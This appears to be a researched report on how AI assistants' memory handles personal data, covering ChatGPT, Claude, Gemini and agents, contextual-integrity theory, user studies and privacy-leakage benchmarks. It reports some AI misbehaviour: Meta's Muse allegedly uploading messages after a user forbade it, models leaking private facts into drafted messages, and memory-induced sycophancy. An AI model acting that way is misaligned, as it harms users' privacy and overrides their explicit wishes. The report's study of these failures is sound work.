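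Users can read and correct ChatGPT's "memory summary", but OpenAI says this page may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or from sources the page doesn't display individually. The company doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. ChatGPT may therefore have a record of a user's illness even if the page doesn't mention it.

Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can now draw on saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's Library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, as well as conversations. ChatGPT now combines a background summary with search, looking for relevant context only when it is likely to improve a reply. There is no separate storage limit on the chat history it can refer to.

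OpenAI had not offered the full system to most users because of the cost of running it. It cut the computing power needed to serve free accounts about fivefold, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that free accounts would soon get memories through dreaming for the first time.

### Claude, from search to topic files

Anthropic first based Claude's memory on search. In September 2025, Claude began each conversation with no profile of the user and had two tools for retrieving past conversations. One searched them by subject, and the other retrieved the most recent ones. Willison confirmed this by asking Claude to list its tools. He preferred this design to ChatGPT's because each search appeared in the conversation, so he could see when Claude consulted his history and what it found.

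That same month Anthropic announced a second feature, at first only for business accounts, which wrote a memory summary that users could view and edit. Claude kept a separate memory for each project, so notes about one client did not enter work for another.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the design again, announcing in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude now adds to its memory during a chat "instead of summarizing conversations after they end". The notes go into short files, one for each topic, which the user can open, edit or delete in the settings. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, Claude has the new date when the next conversation starts.

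OpenAI has moved from notes to a background summary, and Anthropic has done the reverse. Anthropic's version is easier to inspect because, according to the company, the files contain everything Claude remembers, and correcting a business's old name in one file corrects it in every later conversation. The likely drawback is that Claude must select what to keep in the middle of a conversation, as ChatGPT did in 2024. Anthropic doesn't describe a process for updating a note about a July holiday after July ends.

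Memory is on by default for Claude's individual plans, although Claude does not save topics such as health or religion unless the user turns on a setting. The memory files are also shared with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks. If a user discusses a conference in chat, Cowork can later put the headcount and speakers in a budget document. The user has less to explain, but something they mention casually in a chat can end up in a document for colleagues.

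### Gemini and context packing

Google took the search design much further because it already held so much of its users' material. On 14 January 2026 it introduced Personal Intelligence for paying Gemini subscribers in the United States. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) explains that users can connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search with a single tap. The connections are off by default, and users choose which apps to include.

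Woodward, a Google vice president, describes asking Gemini for his minivan's tyre size while at a tyre shop. Gemini suggested all-weather tyres as one option after finding family road trips to Oklahoma in his photos. It then read his number plate from a picture and found the exact version of the van in his email. He had never told Gemini any of this. Connected apps let an assistant build a profile from more than what the user chooses to tell it.

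A user's emails and photos often exceed Gemini 3's million-token context window "by orders of magnitude", according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026). For example, a mailbox with 50,000 emails of 200 words each would contain 10 million words, or about 13 million tokens, before counting photos. Google uses "context packing" to find the relevant pieces of a user's data and combine them into something small enough for the window.

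For a request such as "Plan a list of restaurants for my upcoming trip that are near my hotel", it works roughly as follows:

1. The model works out what it needs to know, such as the dates, the hotel and the user's taste in food.
2. It sends searches to a separate system, which Google calls the Personal Intelligence engine.
3. The engine looks through the connected apps. It uses dense retrieval, which represents each item as a list of numbers so that items with similar meanings have similar numbers. A search for restaurants can then find an email that says only "your table for two is confirmed".
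4. The system selects and condenses the results and places them in the context window.
5. The model writes its recommendations from this material, which may also include past Gemini chats, Search queries and YouTube history.

If the engine selects 20 emails from the imaginary mailbox, the model reads 0.04% of it. The quality of the answer depends heavily on which emails are selected, and several of the errors Google lists come from missing or misread context. Gemini may treat a confirmation email as proof that something happened, and recommend the sequel to a book the user returned the next day. It may suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It may also mistake one person for another, for example by concluding from a receipt that the user likes heavy metal when the user bought the tickets for a brother's birthday.

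A search design doesn't need to store a profile, but some of what it retrieves may still be used for training. Both Google documents say that Gemini does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. Woodward gives prompts and responses as examples of what Google does train on, after steps to filter or obscure personal data. Venkatachary also lists the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that helped to answer a prompt. By that account, a passage from an email could enter the training data if Gemini had used it in an answer.

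### Connected apps and personal agents

An assistant connected to an app may read the app only when a question requires it, or it may keep its own copy. According to an OpenAI help page quoted in a guide by Digital Applied (2026), when a user connects Gmail, Calendar or Drive, ChatGPT "may create an indexed copy" and keep it synced with the original. With memory on, ChatGPT can then use the content to personalise answers that have nothing to do with email. This matters for an audit because the copy is a second store of the user's correspondence, held by a different company.

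OpenAI has also begun to collect context that isn't stored in any app. Tech Brew's *The AI privacy problem we’re opting into* reports that ChatGPT's Computer History feature tracks how a person uses their computer to help ChatGPT better understand what they are doing.

The personal agents that appeared in autumn 2026 depend on this kind of access. An agent carries out tasks over hours or days instead of answering one question at a time, so it needs a lot of information about the person it works for. OpenAI announced its agents, called Dots, on 29 September. The Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), describes a Dot as having its own computer in the cloud, working around the clock, and connecting to more than 4,000 apps through plugins. Users can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams, and over time it learns their preferences, their way of thinking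 and the standard of work they expect. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* that OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20 plan on 2 December.

A Dot could connect to 4,000 apps, though any one user will connect far fewer. The new combination is that a Dot can gather material while its user is asleep and that much of what it learns about that person may come from their work and correspondence, not from anything they typed to it.

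Much of the public information about Muse, Meta's AI agent, comes from its critics. Walsh (2026) writes in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* that Muse reads private messages, emails, financial accounts and contacts, and builds profiles of the user's relationships that it updates every hour. Walsh relies partly on internal instructions published by *TIME*, but his title shows that he opposes Muse, so the details need confirmation from Meta or an independent test. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) alleges that Muse uploaded a user's Apple messages after the user had told it not to.

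One concern about Muse doesn't depend on those allegations. Krištopaitytė (2026) warns in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that its memory could cover friends, relatives and contacts who have never used it. The same is true of any assistant that reads email, because messages and contacts are always partly about other people. If Maya had told a friend about her plans in a message, and the friend had connected that account to an agent, the agent could store a note about Maya's pregnancy, and her own memory settings would have no effect on it.

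## Working out what users expect

Maya could reasonably object if an agent learned of her pregnancy from a friend's mailbox, even if it followed every setting she had chosen. She was willing to tell her friend, so her complaint would be about where the information went next. Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, developed a theory called contextual integrity for judging such cases.

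### Contextual integrity

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. On this view, people don't lose privacy just by sharing something. In an example from *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011), patients expect a doctor to keep their details confidential but accept that the doctor may consult a specialist. They would be dismayed if the doctor sold the details to a marketing company.

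Whether a flow is appropriate depends on its context. Here the word means an area of social life, such as health care, education or friendship, and has nothing to do with a model's context window. Each context has its own roles, activities and purposes, and it has norms, many of them unwritten, about who may pass on what to whom. Nissenbaum describes a flow with five parameters:

1. Subject: the person the information is about.
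2. Sender: whoever passes it on.
3. Recipient: whoever gets it.
4. Information type: for example, a diagnosis, a salary or a vote.
5. Transmission principle: the condition on which the information moves, such as "in confidence", "with the subject's consent", "for sale" or "as the law requires".

An evaluator fills in all five parameters and compares the result with the norms of the context. If they don't match, the flow is, on the face of it, a violation. Consent is only one of many transmission principles, so a flow can be wrong even if someone clicked "agree". It can also be right without consent, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

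A new practice that doesn't match the established norm may still be better than it. Nissenbaum favours the established norm by default, then asks whose interests the new flow of information serves or harms, how it affects wider values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it supports the purposes of the context. In health care, patients who fear that their information will spread may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and sometimes other people's.

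### Maya's question in March and in May

Comparing Maya's folic acid question in March with the raw fish warning in May shows which parameters changed.

| Parameter | March: the folic acid question | May: the restaurant reply |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maya | Maya |
| Sender | Maya | The memory software, using what she wrote in March |
| Recipient | The assistant, as a source of health information | The assistant, as a restaurant guide |
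| Information type | A question about a vitamin | A possible pregnancy |
| Transmission principle | For answering this question | For use in any later conversation |

Memory itself changes one parameter, the transmission principle. If the reply in May had only mentioned that Maya once asked about folic acid, the information type would have been the same as in March, but a question she asked for one purpose would still have become available for every purpose. Taheri and colleagues describe the same change in their interviews with disabled users.

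The information type changed because the model made an inference. Nissenbaum discusses a similar case, in which the American retailer Target analysed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. Companies tend to assume that if they may hold shopping data, they may also hold whatever they derive from it. Nissenbaum argues that if norms transfer at all, the norms for the derived information should apply to the original data, so that a company treats data about vitamin purchases as carefully as data about pregnancy.

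This doesn't require believing that a model can infer anything from anything. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) rejects that belief, partly because developers often fit complicated human traits to data that barely relate to them. An inference about Maya from her question about folic acid could be wrong, since she may have been asking for her sister.

Arguably, information did flow in May, even though the same company held it all along, because Nissenbaum defines recipients by their roles, and a source of health advice has a different role from a restaurant guide. Even if nothing flowed, the theory could cover the case with a sixth parameter for use, which the computer scientist Anupam Datta proposed. Nissenbaum has become "increasingly persuaded" that the theory may need it. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, use the term "contextual migration"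 for cases like this, in which a service legitimately holds information from one context and then uses it in another. In their example, health details from a request for medical advice influence an email to a colleague.

The warning has some value because it could protect a pregnancy. A close friend might say the same thing, but only because Maya had chosen to tell that friend. The warning could also reveal her condition to anyone looking at her phone. If health questions reappear during unrelated tasks, people may stop asking them, just as patients avoid a doctor they don't trust.

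### A service with no single setting

The theory is difficult to apply to a general assistant mainly because the assistant has no single setting with settled norms. Medical confidentiality, by contrast, is centuries old and belongs to a particular profession. Within an hour, an assistant may give health information, recommend a restaurant, edit a letter and listen to someone's troubles. Memory in these products dates only from 2024, so there are few established norms to favour.

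Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by treating each task as a context. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) object in *Position* that a context is a whole social sphere with roles and values, and that general directives, such as sharing as little as possible with third parties, cannot replace its norms. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls the theory "a distant ideal", partly because social norms are so hard to define.

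Nissenbaum answered a similar objection about the internet in 2011. She argued that the internet contains many contexts, since people use it to bank, worship, study and talk to friends. For each use, she advised looking for a familiar activity with the same purpose. Using a search engine resembles research in a library, and many libraries promptly delete borrowing records, so search histories should be strictly confidential. By the same reasoning, Maya's question in March resembles a question to a pharmacist, who wouldn't share it with a hotel concierge, and her request in May resembles one to the concierge.

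When an activity has no familiar counterpart, Nissenbaum recommends starting from its purpose and working back to a norm. She gives the example of a politician's website where citizens can reply. If the site exists to encourage frank discussion, the campaign shouldn't harvest data about the people who comment.

This works well for separate requests but less well for a conversation that mixes several activities. Someone describing a bad week to an assistant may be doing something like talking to a friend, seeing a therapist or writing a diary, and those comparisons lead to different rules. So researchers have also asked users directly what they expect.

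### What 300 ChatGPT users found appropriate

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each participant read 30 short invented scenarios about someone sharing their ChatGPT conversations with an outside organisation, and rated how appropriate each one was from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly varied seven details: the recipient, its location, its purpose, the topics of the conversations, whether the user had been informed or asked, whether the data were anonymised, and whether identifying details had been removed.

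| Change to the scenario | Estimated effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| User not informed, instead of asked in advance | −4.2 points |
| User informed, instead of asked in advance | −0.4, within chance |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 |
| Sent to a big technology company instead of a hospital | +1.3, within chance |
| Sent to an insurance company instead of a hospital | +0.3, within chance |
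| Used for personalised advertising instead of improving users' experience of AI | −0.7, within chance |

Procedural safeguards mattered more than trust in the recipient. Tran and colleagues emphasise the value of asking people in advance, but in their results, telling users without asking them scored almost as well, which suggests that what mattered was whether people knew at all.

The effects are small, however. The estimated rating for sharing conversations with an American hospital was about 34 with no safeguards and about 41 with all three. That is still below the neutral point of 50, so the safeguards didn't make the sharing acceptable to the average participant. People may have disliked the idea of sharing so much that the recipient hardly mattered.

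*PrivacySIM* (2026), a test of how well language models simulate people's privacy choices, says the same survey found sharp differences by recipient and purpose, but the survey's own statistical models showed no such differences.

None of the vignettes was about an assistant reusing information in a later conversation with the same person, but another part of the survey comes closer. Participants rated, again from 0 to 100, how willing they were to let chatbots use various kinds of data in exchange for more personalised answers. The average rating was 63 for chat history, 35 for search history, 21 for data and apps on their device, and 17 for email. When the reward was a premium subscription worth $200 a month, the average for email rose only to 25.

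The same participants were unwilling to have their chat history used to make their social media posts more popular (27). This suggests that, despite the vignette results, they do care where information goes, as contextual integrity predicts. The researchers added these questions after registering their study plans, so the results are more exploratory.

### How people picture the assistant

The expectations behind such ratings may rest on mistaken ideas about the technology. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, a 2025 study by Shuning Zhang and colleagues, reports interviews with 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, mostly students. The researchers used ChatGPT's memory as the main example and found four common ideas of how memory works.

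Some participants thought the assistant's memory ended with the chat window. Others thought their conversations became part of the model's training data, and one feared this had been happening "from the very beginning". A third group, often with technical experience, thought the model selected and summarised points to keep, which is close to how saved memories work. The rest admitted they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

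People's beliefs about what happens to their chats affect what they disclose. Someone who expects a chat to disappear may reveal more than someone who expects it to be used to train a public model. This makes it harder to derive norms from expectations. The belief that an assistant forgets is wrong, but forgetting may still be a reasonable standard for how an assistant should treat a health question. In Nissenbaum's theory, norms can prescribe behaviour as well as describe it.

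Taheri and colleagues found that users also disagree because some think of the assistant as the recipient of what they disclose, while others think of the company behind it. In interviews with 12 disabled participants, six said they found it easier to tell an assistant about a disability than to tell people, because they thought of the assistant as a helper that wouldn't judge them. One was more willing to tell an assistant about being blind than to tell a rideshare driver, because drivers had cancelled after hearing it. Three others thought mainly of the company storing the data, and they disclosed less to an assistant than to a person they trusted.

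The researchers conclude that both groups applied ordinary norms but had different recipients in mind. They cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that fits this explanation. In that survey, 60% of respondents would rather have an AI tool than a person read sensitive documents to them, provided that the tool kept no images and passed none on. If the images went to a technology company, only 17% of disabled respondents would still choose the AI tool. When people are asked whether they trust "the assistant", their answers may therefore combine trust in the tool with trust in the company that receives their data.

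The interviews can't show how common either view is. Two of the three people who thought mainly of the company were among the lightest users, so their caution may partly reflect inexperience.

### Location and inferences

There is much less evidence about location. Participants in the survey by Tran and colleagues classified 14 kinds of personal information by sensitivity. The four they most often called sensitive were their Social Security number, the state of their health, the content of their texts and phone calls, and their physical location over time.

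A record of someone's movements reveals far more than the city Maya's assistant used to find her a restaurant. A person who asks for something "near me" presumably expects the service to use some location, but the survey didn't test this. It also didn't cover a city estimated from an internet address, or precise coordinates that a service deletes after one answer.

Two of Zhang's interviewees worried that an assistant could infer and track their location. Another would share many things but not a permanent home address. One compared having a model draw conclusions about them to "running naked".

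Others described what would help. One wanted the assistant to state what it had inferred and let the user delete it, and another also wanted to see how confident the assistant was. A third wanted to be able to tell it to "shut up" about certain topics. These few people were mostly talking about what a model could infer in principle, so their remarks don't show how most users would react to a particular inference in a reply.

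At least one interviewee in the study by Taheri and colleagues seemed untroubled. This person makes media about blindness, processes the transcripts with ChatGPT, and believes it inferred from them that the interviewee is blind. The interviewee left memory on and welcomed being remembered.

### Held, used here, not told

People who say an assistant "knows too much" may have any of three complaints, and fixing one may not help with the others.

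| Complaint | Maya's version | A remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data were held | "Why does it still have my question from March?" | Don't store it, or delete it | She must repeat anything she wants the assistant to know |
| They were used here | "What has that got to do with dinner?" | Keep health notes out of restaurant requests | The note is still in storage |
| The user wasn't told | "How did it know?" | Name the memory that affected the reply | The assistant still used it |

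Some people object to storage itself, and a more tactful reply would not solve that. One person interviewed by Taheri and colleagues didn't want anything medical saved, and another uses ChatGPT without an account so it can't build a profile of them. A participant in the Chinese study doubted that deleting a memory in the app would remove it from the company's database.

Complaints about how assistants use what they remember often come from people who like memory. One of Taheri's interviewees kept an assistant persona for nutrition and another for mental health. When this person asked the same assistant, in an ordinary chat, where to have dinner with a friend, it objected that the restaurant didn't fit the diet. Another interviewee mentioned a wheelchair taxi company while planning a trip and then found it in every answer. A third did research for clients, and the assistant began to list the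 clients' organisations as places where the interviewee worked.

Using remembered information in the wrong context can also do serious harm. KC and colleagues give the invented example of a cancer survivor who has turned on a chatbot's memory and talks to it about the fear of the cancer returning. National law lets this person withhold the old diagnosis from an insurer. When the chatbot later helps with an insurance form, its draft doesn't mention cancer, but it does mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. The user had agreed to the storage, so checking the memory setting would reveal nothing wrong.

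The third complaint is about explanation. One of Zhang's interviewees pointed out that ChatGPT notified users when it updated a memory but didn't show which memories it had used in an answer. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that by September 2026 ChatGPT's default "Memory Summary" no longer showed individual memory entries, which makes it harder for users to trace an answer to a memory themselves.

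The unrequested Half Moon Bay sign in Willison's dog picture shows how all three differ. He objected to the sign being in the picture, and he learned why it was there only by asking. He wanted a version of memory that worked within a single project, so storage alone was not the problem. OpenAI released such a version three months later.

Two people in the study by Taheri and colleagues judged a memory the assistant brought up by whether it was relevant to the task. One of them also wanted the assistant to explain which memory it was using and why. Relevance addresses the complaint about how a memory is used, and an explanation addresses the complaint about not being told, but an explanation can't make an irrelevant memory useful. One interviewee's assistant ends every suggestion about drinking water with a reminder to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap. The interviewee knows where the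 reminder comes from and scrolls past it. In Maya's case, an explanation could make things worse, because "since you asked about folic acid" would reveal more to anyone reading over her shoulder.

### The wish to be remembered

Seven of the 12 disabled interviewees welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining their needs again. Repetition is physically taxing for people who type slowly or tire easily. One interviewee said of a smart speaker without this kind of memory, "She just cannot remember I'm blind." Taheri and colleagues regard memory as an accessibility feature for some users, and they warn designers to consider who would be worse off if memory became weaker.

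Zhang's interviewees also disliked repeating themselves, especially during long assignments. Some wanted an assistant that felt familiar, and the researchers report that this sense of companionship often outweighed privacy concerns.

*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed people through repeated sessions with an AI agent and found that feeling remembered had the clearest link with later changes in the relationship. This feeling depended partly on how familiar and enjoyable the interaction was, so it doesn't directly measure what the agent recalled. After some memory failures, one participant stopped trying to build a relationship with the agent and used it only for speaking practice.

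Continuity can also lead people to reveal more. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), many users of AI companions (chatbots designed for friendship or romance) said they had shared more as they grew more comfortable. One said it was easy to overshare "by mistake". Another was more careful with ChatGPT.

Users can have all three complaints and still want to be remembered. One of the disabled interviewees was pleased that an assistant remembered their weight when discussing medication doses, but was annoyed when it kept warning them about losing Social Security benefits. A single switch for memory would have suited this person poorly, because they wanted the assistant to remember some facts and leave others alone.

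### What stated preferences do not show

In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of participants called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, but 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed personal finances. At least 29% must have both called such conversations sensitive and discussed health or wellness (82 + 47 − 100). On average, participants doubted that their chats would stay private.

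Users who share sensitive information with an AI assistant can still care about privacy, just as people consider their medical records sensitive and still talk to doctors. Under contextual integrity, they can consistently share information for one purpose and expect it not to be used for others. This is a contradiction only if privacy means secrecy. Some users may also have no good alternative. Taheri and colleagues interviewed one cautious user who could rely on a sighted spouse and a paid visual interpreter, but who pointed out that many blind people can't.

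*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) points out that people often reveal sensitive information to chatbots without being aware of it or thinking carefully about the consequences, so disclosure doesn't prove that they weighed the risk and accepted it. Privacy notices may not help much. Nissenbaum argues that a notice with every detail is too long to understand, while a short one leaves out the details that matter.

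Requests for more control are also a poor guide to how many people would use it. Zhang's interviewees asked for categories, timed deletion and approval of each update, but one had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it. In the American interviews, four of the eight people who discussed choosing whether the assistant should remember each message did not want that control. One of them said it was impossible to specify in advance when a fact would be relevant. All five who discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores liked it. However, the interviewer had suggested some of these designs, and people tend to be polite about an interviewer's ideas.

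Habits that take effort are better evidence of what users expect than stated opinions. One interviewee keeps separate accounts for business, personal life and a hobby, and another repeats the same instructions in every session to keep them from being saved. But these habits are still self-reported, and people can report only what they noticed. Dash and colleagues detected no user request behind most of the memories they examined, so users may never have known about some of the memories that shaped the answers they received. Taheri and colleagues recommend diaries or logs, which could record what an assistant recalled and how the user responded at the time.

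## Deciding what the assistant may use or mention

A service has three ways to stop its assistant from using a fact about a user. It can decline to store the fact, store it but keep it out of the context window, or load it and instruct the model not to bring it up. When all three fail, the result is over-personalisation, the use of personal information that is irrelevant, unwelcome or harmful to the answer.

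### Not storing it: Claude's sensitive topics

According to Anthropic, Claude by default leaves sensitive topics out of its memory, including health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity. The list overlaps with special category data in European law. Users who don't want to keep explaining such things can turn on "include sensitive topics in memory". Claude will then remember, for example, a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes.

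With the setting on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. It does not go back and save anything from earlier chats. If the user declines the notice or later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* Older versions of the mobile app can't display the notice, so Claude saves nothing sensitive from chats in those versions.

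Claude never saves certain information, such as government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks. It tells the user when it can't save something for this reason.

A rule at this stage gives strong protection because a note that doesn't exist can't appear in a later reply. But the rule covers only Claude's memory. The original conversation stays in the chat history, which Claude may also be able to search, so Maya's question about folic acid could still appear in a later reply.

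The rule also depends on recognising a sensitive topic, which is hard when people state a need instead of a diagnosis. For example, a note that someone wants step-free restaurants may point to a disability but can easily be read as only a restaurant preference.

The default also has a drawback. A user who mentions an allergy while the setting is off may assume that Claude will remember it, and discover the mistake only when a recipe includes the allergen.

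### Storing it without loading it

ChatGPT's project-only memory lets users keep context for different tasks separate. Chats in a project can draw on earlier chats in the same project but not on the rest of the user's history. To use his own example, Willison could learn woodworking from an imaginary pangolin without the pangolin affecting his other work.

This works well for people who sort their conversations in advance. Maya would have needed to set up a health project in March before asking one question about a vitamin, which few people would do.

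Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule based on who is present. It is meant for a personal agent that talks to its owner privately and also joins conversations with other people. The software labels each memory with everyone who was there when the agent recorded it. It loads the memory only if all the people in the current conversation are on that list:

V ⊆ A

Here V is the set of people in the current conversation, and A is the set of people who were present when the agent made the record. Suppose Maya told her agent in private that she was pregnant, so A contains only Maya. If her friend Tom joins a chat about dinner, V contains Maya and Tom. Tom is not in A, so the software leaves the record out of what the model reads, and the model can't mention it. If the software can't tell who is present, it loads only public information.

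In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context window. Liu points out that this result follows from the design, because the software compares two lists and doesn't rely on the model's judgment. The test mainly checks whether the software applied the rule correctly.

The rule would not have changed the restaurant reply, because Maya was alone with her assistant in May and the software would have loaded everything. The rule is also hard to apply to summaries, because text that combines many conversations has no single audience. Liu's system withholds such summaries from everyone except the owner. A service that relies on background summaries, as ChatGPT does, would face the same problem if it let other people into a conversation.

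### Loading it without mentioning it

Google's rule for the last stage, according to Venkatachary, is that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health but will discuss the data if the user asks. The raw fish warning would break this rule, but Maya could still ask what she should avoid eating and get an answer based partly on her history. Claude's default doesn't allow such an answer unless the information is somewhere else in the conversation or chat history.

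The rule's weakness is that it relies on the model to show restraint in every reply, and further training can reduce that restraint. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how fine-tuning a model for helpfulness can lead it to share private memories where they don't belong, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Auditors should therefore retest the rule whenever the provider changes the model.

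The rule, at least as Google words it, also allows Gemini to use information without mentioning it. Gemini could read about the folic acid and drop every sushi restaurant from its search without mentioning health. Maya would see no sign that any restaurants had been left out.

### Harmless facts in the wrong place

Claude's and Gemini's rules both concern sensitive subjects, but harmless facts can also spoil a reply. For example, Willison's photo showed his dog sitting on gravel, and ChatGPT added the sea, a flying pelican and a sign with the name of his town, "Half Moon Bay", to give the picture "a playful, location-specific flair". He told it to remove the sign and got the picture he had wanted.

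The town was irrelevant to this request, but a filter for sensitive topics would let its name through. Refusing to store it would make it harder to answer requests about the weather or local restaurants.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) offers a scale for judging relevance, based on whether the user would have thought of the memory when making the request:

- **Ignore:** someone checking the weather would almost never think of their taste for Sichuan food.
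- **Support:** someone ordering food might think of it.
- **Dominate:** a vegetarian ordering food would always think of being vegetarian.

On this scale, ChatGPT should have ignored Willison's town. Maya's case is harder because the scale works only if the model interprets a memory correctly. If she asked about folic acid because she is pregnant, she may well think of her pregnancy when choosing a restaurant, but if she was asking for her sister, the question has nothing to do with her dinner.

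Google lists several similar cases among Gemini's known errors and calls them "tunnel vision". Gemini may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them. It may consider only running socks when asked what socks to buy, because the user has a marathon coming up. It may also keep returning to the fact that the user is a software engineer because of an email about a job. The marathon is relevant to some sock purchases, so checking only whether a memory relates to the request would not catch the error.

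Correcting the model doesn't always help. In another of Google's examples, a user says, "I don't usually eat steak," and Gemini recommends a steakhouse a week later. Google doesn't say how often these errors occur.

*OP-Bench* (2026) divides over-personalisation into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. One of Taheri's interviewees experienced repetition when a wheelchair taxi company appeared in every answer. Across 1,700 test cases, *OP-Bench* found that over-personalisation was widespread once models had memory. Models tended to retrieve memories and give them too much weight even when a request didn't need them.

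### What assistants reveal to other people

Most of the larger experiments measure what an assistant reveals to third parties, for example in an email it drafts. They don't count inferences about the user that the assistant mentions in its replies to that user, but they do test whether a model can judge which facts belong in a particular text.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented 10 people and about 147 facts about each of them, on matters such as health, money, relationships and legal trouble. A model received all the facts about one person and had to write a message, for example to negotiate a lease with a landlord. The average task needed about seven of the facts, while about 84 were clearly inappropriate to share.

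GPT-5 sorted the facts by playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels all three agreed on. Another model then checked which facts each message stated. It didn't count hints or partial statements, so the results probably understate what a careful reader could learn.

The researchers calculated two scores. The violation score is the share of a person's facts that the model revealed in at least one inappropriate message, across all tasks and five attempts at each. The completeness score is the average share of necessary facts that the model included.

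| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's score is the share of facts it revealed inappropriately at least once, not the share of its messages that revealed something inappropriate. Each invented person had about 46 tasks, so five attempts at each produced about 230 messages in which a fact could appear. GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% with five attempts at each task. It also revealed different facts when it received exactly the same prompt again.

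Some of the errors were serious. One message to a financial aid office included a change in blood pressure medication, and another to an emergency room mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus. Models were better at choosing the right subject than the right details. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14% of the unnecessary ones.

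The scores are for 2025 models, so they don't describe current products. *CI-Work*, a benchmark of AI agents in workplaces, found a similar conflict between usefulness and restraint. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%, and the more useful agents often had more violations.

### Secrets that no single conversation contains

A filter that runs when information is stored can check only the information it has at that time. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a set of 288 invented histories in which someone can work out a secret only by combining several conversations.

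In one illustration, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and the code used to book it in another. A later session contains a public directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. A filter would process a date, a code and a directory entry. None of these is sensitive alone, but together they reveal that the user is going to counselling, and when and where.

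Six memory systems processed the histories and passed up to five items to a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model then carried out an ordinary task that didn't require the secret, usually writing to someone else. Its instructions were not to volunteer private facts. A case counted as a disclosure if the model stated the whole secret in at least two of three attempts.

The disclosure rate was between 5.9% and 13.9%, depending on the memory system. It was 22.9% with the full conversations in the context window and zero with no history. The lower rates with memory systems don't necessarily mean better protection, because some systems had failed to save or find all the pieces. When the researchers gave the model everything each system had stored, disclosure rose for all six.

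Organising notes may also make a secret easier to see. With a system called A-Mem, the model disclosed 40 secrets, including 15 it had not disclosed when it had the full conversations.

### Clues in text that mentions nothing

A fact can affect a model's wording even if the model never mentions it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 varying sets of facts about one of the invented people from *CIMemories* and had it write routine messages. They then trained a small model to predict from a message whether a particular fact had been in the context window.

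The trained model flagged a fact as present in 64% of the cases where it was present, but also in 32% of the cases where it was absent. The gap was 32 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a model that only looked for mentions in the text. So the messages contained hidden clues, but these were too weak to identify one person's secrets reliably. The experiment covered only one profile and one model, and it measured what a trained model can extract, not which inferences an assistant mentions to users.

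The clues were much stronger when the researchers instructed a model to protect a number. When asked for a list of random numbers, models tended to avoid the protected one, which helped reveal it. The researchers used harmless-looking answers to recover every two-digit secret they tested with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A stricter instruction could make the problem worse. With Opus, the researchers recovered about 5% of digits, no better than guessing, after a short instruction and 64% after a long, emphatic one. This supports Anthropic's choice to keep identity and account numbers out of memory instead of storing them with a warning.

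### What users see in their own replies

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured replies to the user, which can reveal inferences the assistant has made. Each of its 500 test cases combines a request with 4 to 16 invented memories.

In 200 of the cases, the memories are irrelevant to the request, and the model fails if they affect its reply. The researchers call this cross-domain leakage. Another 200 cases test memory-induced sycophancy, in which a model skews a factual answer towards a belief or identity recorded in memory. For example, a model might recommend mounted animals for a lodge because a memory records that the user considers taxidermy honourable. The other 100 cases require the model to use a memory, so a model can't do well by ignoring all of them.

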